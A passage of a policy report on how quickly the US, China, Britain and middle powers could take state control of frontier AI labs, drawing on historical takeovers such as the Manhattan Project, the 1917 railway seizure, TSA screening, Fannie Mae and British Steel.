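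The estimate is now 18 months old, and private spending has grown enormously since. This weakens one argument for a national project, reasonable in 2025, that Washington would bring in money the companies lacked. The government's main contribution now would be to concentrate existing chips on one project, instead of leaving several labs to use them for separate models and for customers. One way to do this would be to put its own orders first under the Defense Production Act. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points out that taking enough of the supply could amount to a ban on frontier training elsewhere, though she notes that people disagree about whether this is feasible.

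The chips would also already be in use. Taking them from cloud companies would mean cutting off customers, including hospitals, banks and parts of the government. Claiming new data centres as they opened would be much easier, but then the project could grow only as fast as new centres were built.

**Would investors keep paying?** Investors fund the labs because they expect enormous future sales. If a government kept a lab's best model on an isolated network, as the strictest security seems to require, the lab could no longer sell its most valuable product. The recall of Fable 5 has already shown investors that this can happen in an afternoon. The government would have to replace the lost revenue, let the lab go on selling weaker models, or accept that private investment would stop.

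Private investors will sometimes fund work that the state directs. Defence contractors raise money from ordinary investors because the government reliably buys what they make. A lab with a long, generous contract could probably do the same, though investors would value it more like an arms manufacturer than a company that might transform the economy. Harris and Harris also argue that if powerful AI turns out to be decades away, the data centres will still be useful for running today's models, much as the cables laid during the dot-com boom later carried the traffic as the internet grew. This argument applies to chips and power supplies, but less well to a shielded site with no connection to any customer.

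None of these sums includes compensation for the labs' owners, which would be a far larger bill if the government bought the companies outright.

### Who in government could run it?

The government has many people who can buy AI, fewer who can test it and hardly any who have built a frontier model. In 2025 a former lab researcher told Harris and Harris that "the government doesn't really know what's going on in the labs". The 2026 reviews have improved the situation. The testing centre CAISI and the NSA assessed the safeguards on Fable 5 within weeks, though with considerable help from Anthropic.

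Still, the specialist teams are small. Congress gave CAISI's predecessor up to $10 million for 2024, less than some labs pay a single researcher. Britain's AI Security Institute, among the largest government teams of its kind, says it has more than 100 technical staff. The Energy Department's 17 national laboratories employ about 40,000 scientists, engineers and technicians and have decades of experience with supercomputers and classified work. But most of that experience is in physics and simulation, and no federal agency is publicly known to have trained a frontier language model.

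Testing a model also requires different skills from directing a lab. Testers find out what a finished system can do, while research directors choose among hundreds of possible experiments that compete for the same chips, most of which will fail. A few dozen good testers could tell the government that a lab was doing something dangerous, but they could not replace its research directors. Any government would therefore keep most of the existing management, at least at first.

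### Three designs and how long each would take

The call for a national project entered official politics in November 2024, when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to and acquire artificial general intelligence. But its detailed proposals relied on contracts and did not call for merging or seizing companies. The commission wanted Congress to fund multi-year agreements with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon to give AI supplies its highest priority rating.

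A government could organise such a project in broadly three ways. Nobody has published a tested timetable for any of them, so the times below are estimates. They are counted from a firm decision until the project is doing frontier research under state control.

| Design | What has to happen first | Estimated transition |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors under government direction | Contracts and clearances | 6 to 12 months |
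| One merged national project | Legal authority, then combining rival teams and systems | 1 to 2 years |
| Allied consortium | An international agreement, then shared sites and security rules | 2 to 5 years |

**The government could hire the labs as contractors.** The companies would keep their staff and managers, while the government set the goals and controlled access to the models. Government agencies know how to do this because private contractors already run most of the Energy Department's national laboratories. A willing lab could sign a contract in weeks. Most of the time would then go to security clearances. However, several labs would continue to compete, each with its own secrets to protect. A lab could also refuse the terms, as Anthropic did with the Pentagon.

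**One merged project** would end the domestic race and leave only one set of models to guard, but it would be difficult to assemble. Google announced the merger of its two main AI teams, Google Brain and DeepMind, in April 2023 and released the first Gemini model less than eight months later, but those teams already had the same owner and the same kind of chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have different software, hardware and views about safety, and some of their leaders dislike one another. The merged project might take months to work as well as the best of the three had on its own.

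A merged project would also need someone to restrain it, because competition would no longer do so. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether centralisation is a good idea, but sets out seven safety features for a centralised project. The most important is a board of technical experts with legal power to approve or block the training of new models. Others include rules for pausing the work, a risk team independent of the people managing the risks, and a way for staff to challenge decisions anonymously. The board's power would require an act of Congress, so a project that a president started by executive order would begin without a board that had this power.

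A channel for urgent warnings could be ready sooner. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, which American intelligence agencies set up for this purpose in 1959. In its first year, it cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Deciding what to report would take longer, because the science of testing AI for dangerous abilities is still young.

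**An allied consortium** would pool money, chips and researchers from several democracies. This would ease the staffing problem, because British or Canadian researchers could join as citizens of a member country rather than as foreigners. It might also reassure allies who fear an American monopoly. But treaties are slow. European governments set up a provisional council for CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1952. Its convention came into force in 1954, and its first particle accelerator started in 1957.

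Governments can move faster with a provisional agreement. Eleven countries signed the interim agreements for Intelsat, a satellite communications organisation, in August 1964, and its first satellite was in orbit by the following April. The permanent agreements took effect only in 1973. Intelsat started quickly partly because an American company was already developing the satellite. An AI consortium built around one existing lab might have the same advantage, but its members would still have to agree on who could see the model weights, a much more sensitive matter than telephone service.

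Using contractors is the best of the three options for a government in a hurry. It avoids the pay limits and the merger, and it leaves the research to people who know how to do it. The government could merge the contractors later if it found that competition was making the work unsafe.

### Is the Genesis Mission a start?

The Energy Department's Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025, is the closest thing to a national AI project already under way. It aims to speed up science. The order directed the department to connect its supercomputers, scientific data and automated laboratories in one platform, and to train AI models and agents for problems in areas such as energy, biotechnology and materials. The department was given 270 days, until August 2026, to demonstrate a first version on at least one problem. By December 2025, 24 organisations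 had signed agreements to take part, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

Genesis helps most with organisation. It gives the national laboratories practice in working with frontier labs and puts AI companies in contact with a department that has run secret research since the 1940s. It also offers a workforce in which many people hold high-level clearances, although expertise in nuclear physics is not a substitute for expertise in AI research.

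Genesis adds less computing power. The largest machine announced for the department's AI work in 2025, Solstice at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, was to have 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. That is very large for a public laboratory but well short of the biggest commercial clusters. Genesis also does not give the government custody of the companies' models.

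## How long did comparable takeovers take?

Governments have taken legal control of large private businesses within days and kept them running under new direction. They did this when a suitable law existed or the legislature was willing to pass one, and when the people who ran the business stayed in their jobs. Takeovers were much slower when the state had to hire a workforce or build something new. The United States took a year to put federal staff at its airport checkpoints, and almost six years to go from the first warning about an atomic bomb to testing one.

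Each of the five cases below is divided into three intervals: how long the government took to decide once it recognised the danger, how long it then took to get legal control, and how long after that it took to get working control, meaning that the state could make the operation do what it wanted. The starting dates are partly a judgement, because officials often have vague warnings for years. The count starts when senior officials had a warning specific enough to act on.

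### The atomic bomb, 1939–1947

Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt on 2 August 1939, warning that nuclear chain reactions might lead to extremely powerful bombs. The National Park Service lists 2 August as the day Roosevelt received it, but a Department of Energy history dates his first discussion of the letter to 11 October. A government committee on uranium met ten days later. By 1 November it had recommended buying graphite and uranium oxide for research, according to the chronology in *The Manhattan Project*.

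After this quick start, Roosevelt took two years to commit to a large project. On 9 October 1941 he decided to speed up the work after a briefing from Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research. He also put the secretary of war and the Army's chief of staff in the group that would guide it. Quist points out in *Security Classification of Information* that this more or less settled that the Army would manage the project once it became large. The Army took over on 17 June 1942, eight months after Roosevelt's decision. The Department of Energy's *Timeline of Events* gives 19 January 1942 as the date Roosevelt approved production of the bomb. Counting from then would make the time to the decision three months longer and the time from decision to handover three months shorter.

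The research was already under government direction, so Roosevelt could move it to the Army with an instruction and had no company to seize. Even so, the Army's first months went badly. According to the Nuclear Museum, the project had no way to settle disagreements between the scientists' committee and the military, which made it harder to get scarce materials. On 17 September the Army put Leslie Groves in charge of the whole project, and two days later he chose the Oak Ridge site in Tennessee.

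The Manhattan Project tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, 37 months after the US Army took over the work. Much of that time went into building plants to make enriched uranium and plutonium, which chemists had discovered only in 1941. Private firms ran the plants under contract, and the project employed over 130,000 people.

Congress legislated last, with a bill that Senator Brien McMahon introduced in December 1945 and President Truman signed on 1 August 1946. The civilian Atomic Energy Commission took charge on 1 January 1947. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave it ownership of all fissionable material and of every plant that could produce enough for a bomb. Anyone who already owned such material was entitled to fair compensation. Contractors could keep running the plants, so their workers did not have to become government employees.

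### Secret from the moment of creation

Quist considers the Act's controls on information stricter than any Congress has imposed before or since. They cover "Restricted Data", which the Act defined as all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power. Anything that fits this definition is secret as soon as it exists, which is why specialists call it "born classified". Other information becomes classified only when an official decides it needs protection, whereas the government's only decision about Restricted Data is whether to release it.

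The rule applies even to people who have never worked for the government. When the government tried to stop *The Progressive* from publishing its hydrogen bomb article in 1979, it argued that parts of the article could be secret even if they were the author's own original work, according to a column in the New York Law Journal. Officials have rarely used the rule this way. The Federation of American Scientists reported what it thought was the only time the government had classified privately produced information under the Act, but later published a correction because officials remembered two more cases, both involving laser technology.

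McMahon's first draft would have left basic science free and restricted only the related technical information, but nobody could find a workable line between the two, so Congress controlled both. A similar law for AI would have the same problem, probably in a worse form, because a technique that makes a model better at writing software may also make it better at hacking.

Nuclear scientists began keeping their work secret long before any law required it. In February 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard began asking colleagues not to publish their work on nuclear fission. He failed that year, partly because he couldn't reach an agreement with the leading French team. By June 1940, 16 months after he started, a committee of American scientists was reviewing papers before publication.

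The Americans' decision to hold back papers may have made a real difference. One of the papers showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got them wrong and ignored graphite for the rest of the war.

### The railways, 1917–1920

When the United States entered the First World War in April 1917, the railway companies promised to run their lines as a single system. By autumn, loaded freight cars were piling up around the eastern ports. Antitrust law discouraged the companies from pooling their traffic, and government agencies had marked so many shipments as urgent that the label was little use. In early December the railways' regulator recommended unified operation, under the president if necessary. About three weeks later, on 26 December, President Wilson announced a takeover, and he took possession on the 28th.

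Wilson could move so quickly because Congress had already given him the power. A clause in the Army's funding law of August 1916 let the president take over transport systems in wartime. Congress passed it more than seven months before the United States entered the war and 16 months before Wilson used it.

Trains kept running because Wilson's railway chief, Treasury Secretary William McAdoo, told the companies' officers and employees to carry on with their jobs. Clearing the backlog took longer because the winter was severe, and congestion lasted into 1918. That May, McAdoo replaced the railways' presidents with federal managers, many of whom came from the same companies.

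Congress settled the terms only on 21 March 1918, twelve weeks after the government took over the railroads. It guaranteed the owners an income based on their average earnings over three earlier years, which gave them less reason to fight the takeover. The companies got their lines back on 1 March 1920, almost 16 months after the armistice. By then federal control had cost the government more than $1 billion.

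### Airport screening, 2001–2002

Before September 2001, American airlines hired private security firms to screen their passengers. After the attacks of 11 September, it took 69 days to enact a law replacing this system, even though the danger was obvious. The Senate passed a bill 100 to 0 on 11 October, but many members of the House wanted private firms to keep doing the work under federal supervision. President Bush signed the compromise, the Aviation and Transportation Security Act, on 19 November.

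The Act created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) and gave it three months to take over screening. The TSA took over the existing contracts on 17 February 2002, and private screeners stayed at the checkpoints while it spent another nine months recruiting their replacements. By the legal deadline of 19 November 2002, federal screeners were working at more than 400 airports, and only five airports kept private screeners, as part of a trial.

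TSA had to hire tens of thousands of people for the takeover. It put some of them to work before finishing their background checks, and later dismissed more than 1,000 because the checks turned up problems. If working control requires a properly vetted workforce, the takeover took well over a year.

The TSA is the closest of the five cases to the staffing problem at a frontier lab, but its recruits needed only a few weeks of training and replaced people whose skills were fairly common.

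### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, 2008

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy or guarantee mortgages so that banks can lend more. In the summer of 2008 they owned or guaranteed about $5 trillion of American home loans, and in July their share prices collapsed. On 13 July Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson asked Congress for emergency powers to support them. President Bush signed a law granting those powers on 30 July, 17 days later.

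The law created a stronger regulator that could place either company in conservatorship. In a conservatorship, the regulator takes over the powers of the directors, managers and shareholders, but the company still exists and its shareholders keep their shares. Officials waited another five weeks, while confidence in the companies kept falling. They met the companies' leaders on Friday 5 September and took control the next day, with the boards' consent. On Monday both companies opened for business under new chief executives.

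The government had several advantages. Its examiners already worked inside both companies. The companies could borrow cheaply only because investors assumed the government would rescue them, so their boards could not resist for long. The new law also protected directors from shareholders' lawsuits if they agreed to a takeover, and the Treasury promised each company up to $100 billion. The conservatorships were meant to be temporary but have lasted more than 15 years.

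### British Steel, 2025–2026

British ministers had more than two years of warnings about British Steel and then took control in less than a fortnight. Its Chinese owner, Jingye, asked for financial support in December 2022 and said in July 2024 that it would have to close the two blast furnaces at Scunthorpe. As late as 28 March 2025, officials advised ministers not to stop the closures. The business department later said it had no budget or legal power to intervene at the time, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the government's intervention in British Steel's Scunthorpe site* (2026).

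Three days after that advice, the department learned that cancelled orders and diverted cargoes had left the plant only days from minimum levels of raw materials. A blast furnace that cools down is costly and complicated to restart, so ministers had a hard deadline. They offered to buy the materials themselves, but by 10 April they still had no agreement with Jingye.

On Saturday 12 April 2025, Parliament returned from its Easter break and passed the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act as emergency legislation in one day. The Act lets a minister direct how a steel company uses its plant. If the company disobeys, or seems likely to, the minister can do anything the company could do, such as appointing managers or paying wages, and can enter the site by force. The Act did not transfer Jingye's shares. The government had considered emergency legislation in October 2024, so officials had earlier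 work to draw on.

Officials and consultants were at the plant that evening, and the government barred Jingye's representatives. British Steel had an interim chief executive two days later, and on 22 April, ten days after the Act, it announced that it had secured both furnaces. But on 25 April the plant was one day away from its minimum level of iron ore pellets. The existing workforce kept the plant running, and the department's own steel team had only 20 people before the takeover.

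Progress since then has been much slower. Production missed its target almost every week until at least January 2026, partly because the equipment was old. Ministers had planned to decide on the company's ownership by the end of July 2025 but missed that date. In May 2026 the UK government gave up on buying the company and announced a nationalisation bill. The Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Act 2026 became law on 15 July, and the state became the owner the next day, 15 months after taking control.

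The final cost to the government is also still unsettled. It had provided £555 million by June 2026 and was still spending £1.3 million a day in September, when the Public Accounts Committee complained that the government had no credible plan to make the company sustainable (*As British Steel costs top half a billion pounds, PAC asks govt*, 2026). An independent evaluation will determine whether Jingye gets any compensation (Kirka, *'British Steel now belongs to the British people'*, 2026). Jingye says the offer was "virtually zero" and has started consultations under an investment treaty (Global Times, *China's Jingye Group demands full compensation from UK over British Steel nationalization*, 2026).

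### What carries over to a frontier lab?

How fast a government decides seems to depend mostly on whether a visible problem forces a decision. British ministers acted in 12 days when they saw that the furnaces were about to run out of ore. Roosevelt had only the forecast in Einstein's letter, and he took two years. Decisions about AI could follow either pattern. The Fable 5 order came about a day after Amazon's warning, but that warning concerned a specific flaw in a product already on sale. A warning that a lab may soon build something dangerous is more like Einstein's letter, and officials might study it for a long time.

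The time past takeovers took to get legal control is the best guide to AI, because it depends more on the legislature than on the industry. But a president could not move as fast as Wilson did, since Congress has passed nothing like the 1916 railway clause for AI. The laws of 2001 and 2008, which Congress passed 69 days and 17 days into a crisis, are better comparisons. Congress might take longer over AI, because the labs would be fighting for their main business, while the airlines had much less to lose by giving up security checks. A president who didn't wait for Congress could lose in court, as Truman did over the steel mills in 1952.

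Britain passed its law in one day, but that is a poor guide to how quickly the United States could legislate. A British government usually has a majority in the House of Commons, while an American president may face a hostile Congress.

The short times for gaining working control are the most misleading. The government wanted the railways, the mortgage companies and British Steel to keep operating, so it could leave most of their staff alone. It could probably gain this kind of control over an AI lab within days if the managers co-operated. A lab would be easier to take over than a steelworks in one respect, because officials could copy the weights to their own servers.

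But a government that takes custody of a lab for security reasons will probably want to change how it works. It may want to restrict access to the models, vet or remove the foreign staff, take some products off the market and keep out spies. These changes are more like replacing the airport screeners, which took nine months, or building Oak Ridge. The lab's customers might also lose the product they were paying for, whereas passengers could still take the train after Wilson's takeover.

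Physical assets also gave governments time they would not have with an AI lab. Jingye could let the stocks at Scunthorpe run down, but it could not take the furnaces to China. Someone could copy a lab's weights abroad during negotiations, and a later court order might not recover every copy. Researchers could also leave and take their knowledge with them. Two years of talks followed by a sudden takeover would therefore be much riskier with an AI lab than with a steelworks.

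### Why the Manhattan Project is a poor guide

The Manhattan Project's timetable is a poor guide to how long a state takeover of AI would take, although the project is a popular analogy. When the Army took control, it had neither a bomb nor the plants to make one, and the first test came 37 months later. A government that took over a frontier lab would have a working model on the first day, so it would not need to repeat those 37 months. If it wanted new secure data centres, though, it would have to wait for construction, as the Army did.

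In other ways the Army had an easier job. Atomic bombs had no commercial market, so it had no customers to cut off and no investors to satisfy. It could also build secrecy into the project from the start. In 1940 so few people were working on fission that one committee could hold back the most important American papers. AI researchers have been publishing their methods for years, and a born-classified rule could not make those papers secret again.

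The Army was also more flexible about foreigners than today's clearance system. Enrico Fermi was still an Italian citizen when he led the team that achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction in December 1942, while the United States was at war with Italy. Under current rules he could not get a clearance. Unlike the problem of copyable weights, this is an obstacle a government could remove by changing the rules.

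The comparison is weakest on copying. Soviet spies obtained the design of the plutonium bomb from Los Alamos, but the Soviet Union still had to make the plutonium, and it didn't test its first bomb until August 1949, four years after the American test. The 1946 Act worked partly because anyone who knew how to build a bomb still needed material that the commission owned. The nearest equivalent for AI is chips, but private companies and rival states already own huge numbers of them. A thief with enough chips could start using a stolen model almost immediately.

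After Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, the new commission needed five months to take charge, even though the government already ran the programme. The Nuclear Museum describes an enormous transfer of sites, materials and thousands of workers. A government that created a new agency to run the AI labs might need about as long just for the handover. Giving the job to an existing department might save some of that time.

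The table compares the five cases. The test for working control differs between them, so the last column gives it for each case.

| Case | Danger to decision | Decision to legal control | Legal control to working control | Test of working control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | 2 years | 8 months | 3 years 1 month | A successful test |
| US railways | About 3 weeks | 2 days | Same day, but months to clear the backlog | Trains running under federal orders |
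| Airport screening | 10 weeks | 3 months | 9 months | Federal screeners at nearly all commercial airports |
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | About 8 weeks, including 17 days for the law | About 1 day | 2 days | Open for business under new chief executives |
| British Steel | 12 days | Same day | 10 days | Both furnaces secured |

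## Would China or other governments be faster?

China could probably take legal control of one of its AI labs within days, faster than the United States could, because no Chinese court or legislature is likely to block the leadership. But Beijing has less need to do it, since it can already steer its labs without running them. Britain could pass a law almost as quickly, but Google DeepMind's models and chips would probably be out of its reach. Most other governments have no frontier lab to take over and would have to build one first.

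### What Beijing can already do

The Cairo Review calls the idea that Beijing could nationalise its labs overnight "partly true and mostly misleading". The true part is that the state has many ways to make a company obey without passing a new law. The Communist Party has its own channels into private firms, developers have to register their models, and regulators can open a review of a company's data or cybersecurity.

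The Chinese government can also move suddenly. In November 2020 regulators halted the share sale of the payments company Ant Group two days before trading was due to start. This was early in what Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025) calls the "Crackdown Era", when the Party reasserted control over technology companies. From late 2022 the government loosened its restrictions again to revive growth, so it has some experience of how heavy control can hurt the economy.

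Beijing has tightened its control over AI researchers in steps. In March 2025 it reportedly only advised AI executives against travelling to the US, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*. By May 2026 top AI staff at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to go abroad, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026). In September the government extended the rule to the spouses and children of some executives. It was not a blanket ban, but officials planned to add more names, according to 黃's *怕都跑去美國？* (2026).

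So Beijing took about a year to go from advice to compulsion. Its published rules came into force much sooner after they were announced. One set took a month, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*. It limits sending technical staff abroad to work on technologies that China bans from export. Another set, which lets the authorities stop citizens from leaving if they have broken the rules on technology exports, took about two months. An analyst quoted in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) thinks officials could easily stretch this second set.

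Beijing can also act against companies that have already left China. In December 2025 Meta announced that it would buy Manus, an AI agent company that had moved from China to Singapore, as Egypt Independent reported. China's planning agency banned the purchase on 27 April 2026, according to Agentic Phenomenology's *China AI* (2026), and Meta had to undo the $2 billion deal. The ban came about four months after the announcement. The recall of Fable 5 was much faster, but the Manus case was less urgent because no dangerous product was on sale.

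In September, China's data regulator was also checking whether DeepSeek and another lab, Moonshot, had passed their users' queries to Anthropic's Claude, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026). An investigation like this gives officials a good opportunity to ask the labs for other things.

Control over computing power is less developed. According to DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan*, the plan calls for more work on a national network that would pool computing power and send jobs wherever there is spare capacity. American export controls have made advanced chips scarce in China, so whoever ran such a network would have a lot of influence over the labs that depended on it.

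### Does the state own the labs already?

Some of them would be slightly faster. When DeepSeek raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion) in June 2026, most investors had to put their money into a partnership run by the founder, Liang Wenfeng, and lock it up for five years. The exception was a national AI investment fund, which bought shares directly and kept its voting rights, according to TrendForce (2026). But the fund put in only 1 billion yuan, which would buy less than 0.3% of the company at the reported valuation of more than $50 billion. *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reported that the biggest backer was Liang himself.

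WireScreen's *China and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found a similar pattern at Moonshot in August. It traced 18.1% of the lab's Beijing company to 18 government bodies, some of which held their stakes through several layers of ownership. The founder held 51.8%.

The state's share may be growing. DeepSeek raised nearly $16 billion more in October, partly from some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* already describes DeepSeek as partially state-owned and argues that its valuation depends on the expectation of long-term state support. A lab in that position would find it hard to refuse an official request, even if the state held few votes.

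### Why steer instead of seizing?

The Cairo Review argues that Beijing has so many ways to influence AI labs that it gains little from formally owning them. Seizure could also damage Chinese labs, which depend on elite engineers, commercial customers and the freedom to experiment. A lab that lost its best researchers or spent its time reporting to officials could fall behind even with privileged access to state computers.

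This seems right about ownership but less clearly right about custody, since Beijing could take charge of the models and the staff while leaving Liang with his shares.

The best evidence that it has not done so is how freely the labs still behave. DeepSeek, Moonshot and others publish the weights of their best models, whereas state custody would mean restricting access to them. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* notes that the government could have stopped them and infers that officials did not consider recent releases such as Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 an unacceptable risk. The labs also poach one another's staff, which a state directing their work would be unlikely to want, and fight price wars that, according to War on the Rocks, Beijing cannot fully control.

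However, the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* argued in October 2025 that state institutions, elite labs and companies were already working together towards general AI, with milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035. The travel rules fit that reading, because governments do not usually vet the personal travel of people whose work they consider ordinary business. China therefore seems to have the first two degrees on the ladder of control and part of the third. It can see what its labs are doing, stop a release and restrict the staff, but there is no public sign that it chooses their experiments.

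The Cairo Review lists five things that could push Beijing further:

- an indispensable lab that resists guidance
- a serious safety or political incident
- a war or an acute crisis, for example over Taiwan
- evidence that American labs have crossed a dangerous threshold while China still depends on private firms
- loss of control over computing power, for example through offshore data centres or foreign capital

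Even then, it expects tighter licensing and compulsory government access to come before any expropriation. The Manus case supports this. When Beijing objected to foreign ownership of a promising company, it blocked the sale and limited American investment in sensitive technology, but did not take over the company.

### How long would Chinese custody take?

Issuing the order might take China a day. Staffing the project would be easier than in the United States, because China would not have to exclude a large share of its researchers for being foreign, and its travel rules already make it harder for researchers to leave the country. Some would probably still do worse work or quit AI.

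Beijing would also have to stop Chinese labs from publishing model weights, because nobody can take exclusive custody of a model that anyone can download. This would hurt the labs commercially. Asia Society reports that they earn little at home from general assistants and rely increasingly on customers abroad.

Beijing could not hurry the security work. A Chinese lab would have to keep out American intelligence agencies, which are at least as capable as China's, and would wait about as long as the American labs for secure chips and buildings. If Beijing decided to act in early 2027, it could plausibly have a lab doing the state's research within a few months but still be unable to protect the results until around 2030.

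### How each side's moves affect the other

A move by either government gives the other a reason to act. According to The Cairo Review, Chinese analysts treat the Pentagon's fight with Anthropic, and the presence of Anthropic engineers at the NSA, as proof that Washington will not let private values override national security. American analysts often say that China's labs are effectively nationalised. Each side can present its next step as catching up, which critics of securitisation fear could make conflict more likely.

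Actual cases are harder to find than warnings, and the clearest is Manus. According to a Bloomberg report relayed by InternetUA, Meta's purchase of Manus made Chinese officials more worried about losing technology and talent, and the travel restrictions followed. An American company triggered this response without an order from Washington.

China's success with open models has prompted talk of new American restrictions. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how, by 22 July, a group of American start-ups was lobbying against reported plans to restrict Chinese open-weight models. A clear Chinese lead would probably have a larger effect, because it would undermine the argument that private competition is keeping America ahead.

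But a rival's move can also slow a government down. When Washington made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5, foreign customers learned they could lose an American model overnight, and Chinese open models became more attractive. As long as that is true, Beijing has a reason to let its labs keep publishing, because it would lose this advantage if it locked them down.

### Britain has the people but not the chips

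Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but Google has owned it since 2014, and it relies on Google's computers, most of which are in other countries. Britain therefore hosts many of the researchers but has little control over the lab's owner or the computers it uses.

The UK Parliament could change the law very fast, as it did for British Steel. Ministers can also make emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 to requisition property, but these lapse after 30 days unless ministers make new ones. Using either power against Google DeepMind would get the government some offices and computers, but not necessarily the model weights or the staff. The weights could be on servers in America, and the US Commerce Department could send Google the same kind of letter it sent Anthropic, forbidding Google to hand them over. The staff could resign or move to California.

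Britain is better able to assess frontier models than to control them. Its AI Security Institute and its American counterpart published a joint assessment of Kimi K3's hacking ability on 23 July, a week after the model came out, without having any power over its developer, Moonshot. British officials would probably get more from a useful agreement with Google than from a seizure.

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister's office published Andy Burnham's call for countries to agree that humans must always stay in control of AI. Burnham intends to pursue this through Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027, and Business Quarter reported in December that he wants international principles before a dedicated AI bill. Unless he decides to legislate first, compulsory British controls on frontier labs look unlikely before 2028.

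### Could middle powers build their own?

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Oxford's AI governance initiative, argues that middle powers could reach the frontier together. It argues that existing and planned computing power could produce frontier models "in the next few years", though keeping up would probably take much more investment. The paper does not say how long the partnership would take to set up, and accepts that the designs of older collaborations such as CERN would need significant changes to work fast enough.

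Countries other than the US and China have a stronger case on talent than on chips. Of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers, 87 come from or work in these countries. This count is generous because it includes people who left their home countries long ago and may not want to return, but it shows where a project could recruit.

The other G7 countries have far fewer AI chips than the United States. In October 2025 the six had about 79,000 H100 equivalents, a measure based on one of Nvidia's chips, against 1,079,000 in America. The European Union plans up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each, which Abecassis and colleagues expect by 2027. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, a single American site, Colossus 2, already has about 550,000.

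Costs are also rising quickly. Abecassis and colleagues project that one leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, but they record that Anthropic's chief executive expected runs of $5–10 billion by 2026. If he was right, the partnership would be two years further behind than its budget assumed. Better methods might still let it catch up, and the blueprint partly relies on them.

The events of June 2026 strengthened the political case. Woodward and Rogoyski, both at the University of Surrey, compare the recall of Fable 5 to American control of GPS. The possibility that Washington might switch off the satellites was enough to make Europe build its own system, Galileo. The comparison also suggests that Europe could be slow, since its ministers agreed to fund Galileo in 2002 and the first services began in December 2016.

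It also leaves out the AI-specific problem that most of the chips would come from American companies. A government that can withdraw a model can also restrict chips. The United Arab Emirates has put about $148 billion into AI since early 2024 but has still had to accept American export conditions and limits on working with China.

Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that no state outside the US and China is credibly on course to develop frontier AI independently. For countries starting with little, they recommend domestic data centres that run open-weight or licensed models for the government and critical services. These would be far cheaper, costing tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. They also advise keeping copies of the weights in case the US or China later cuts off the supply.

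Such a country would have custody of a model, but not the best one. In the joint British and American tests, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the leading American models completed 28.5. Kimi K3 is good enough for a lot of defensive work, but it would be a poor substitute if an attacker had the better model.

### Who could get how far, and when?

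The times below are estimates, counted from a firm decision unless they give a year.

| Government | Visibility and a veto | Compulsory security or directed work | Custody |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, over its own labs | Already has both | Partly in place; months for the rest | Days in law and months in practice, but years to secure |
| Britain, over Google DeepMind | Some visibility by agreement; weeks for a veto over releases in Britain | Months, for British sites and staff | Days in law, but of little use without Google and Washington |
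| A middle power alone | Visibility by invitation; months for a ban at home | Little prospect | About a year, for an open-weight model behind the frontier |
| A group of middle powers | Only over a lab they build | Only over a lab they build | 2029 to 2032, if they decide in early 2027 |

China's speed advantage over the United States is therefore largest at the start, before security becomes the bottleneck for both. A Chinese takeover that began a year earlier than an American one might not produce a secure lab any sooner.

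## How soon could the systems arrive that the state would want to control?

AI that can do most of the work of AI research could arrive in 2027, and some well-known forecasters now think it probably will. Figures from inside OpenAI and Google suggest it will take longer, possibly into the 2030s. But some of the systems a government might want to control already exist, so the deadline for taking control depends on what the government is worried about.

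### Four possible deadlines

1. Models worth stealing have existed for years. The six Chinese companies that copied capabilities from American models on a large scale clearly thought so.
2. Models that are dangerous in the wrong hands had arrived by April 2026, at least for hacking, when Anthropic decided not to put Mythos Preview on general sale.
3. Automated AI research, in which AI systems do most of the work of developing better ones, has not arrived, although AI is already speeding the work up.
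4. AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks has not arrived either.

A government that mainly fears theft or hacking is therefore already late. The third deadline is the most useful for a government considering custody. Once AI systems are doing the research, progress could speed up a lot, and a lab could turn a small lead into a very large one within months. The fourth deadline is too late to plan around, because by then the models would outperform the officials sent to supervise them.

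The third deadline is imprecise. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, divides it into two milestones. An "automated coder" is AI so good that a lab would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to write software. A "superhuman AI researcher" is roughly AI that a lab would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

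### How long a task can AI complete?

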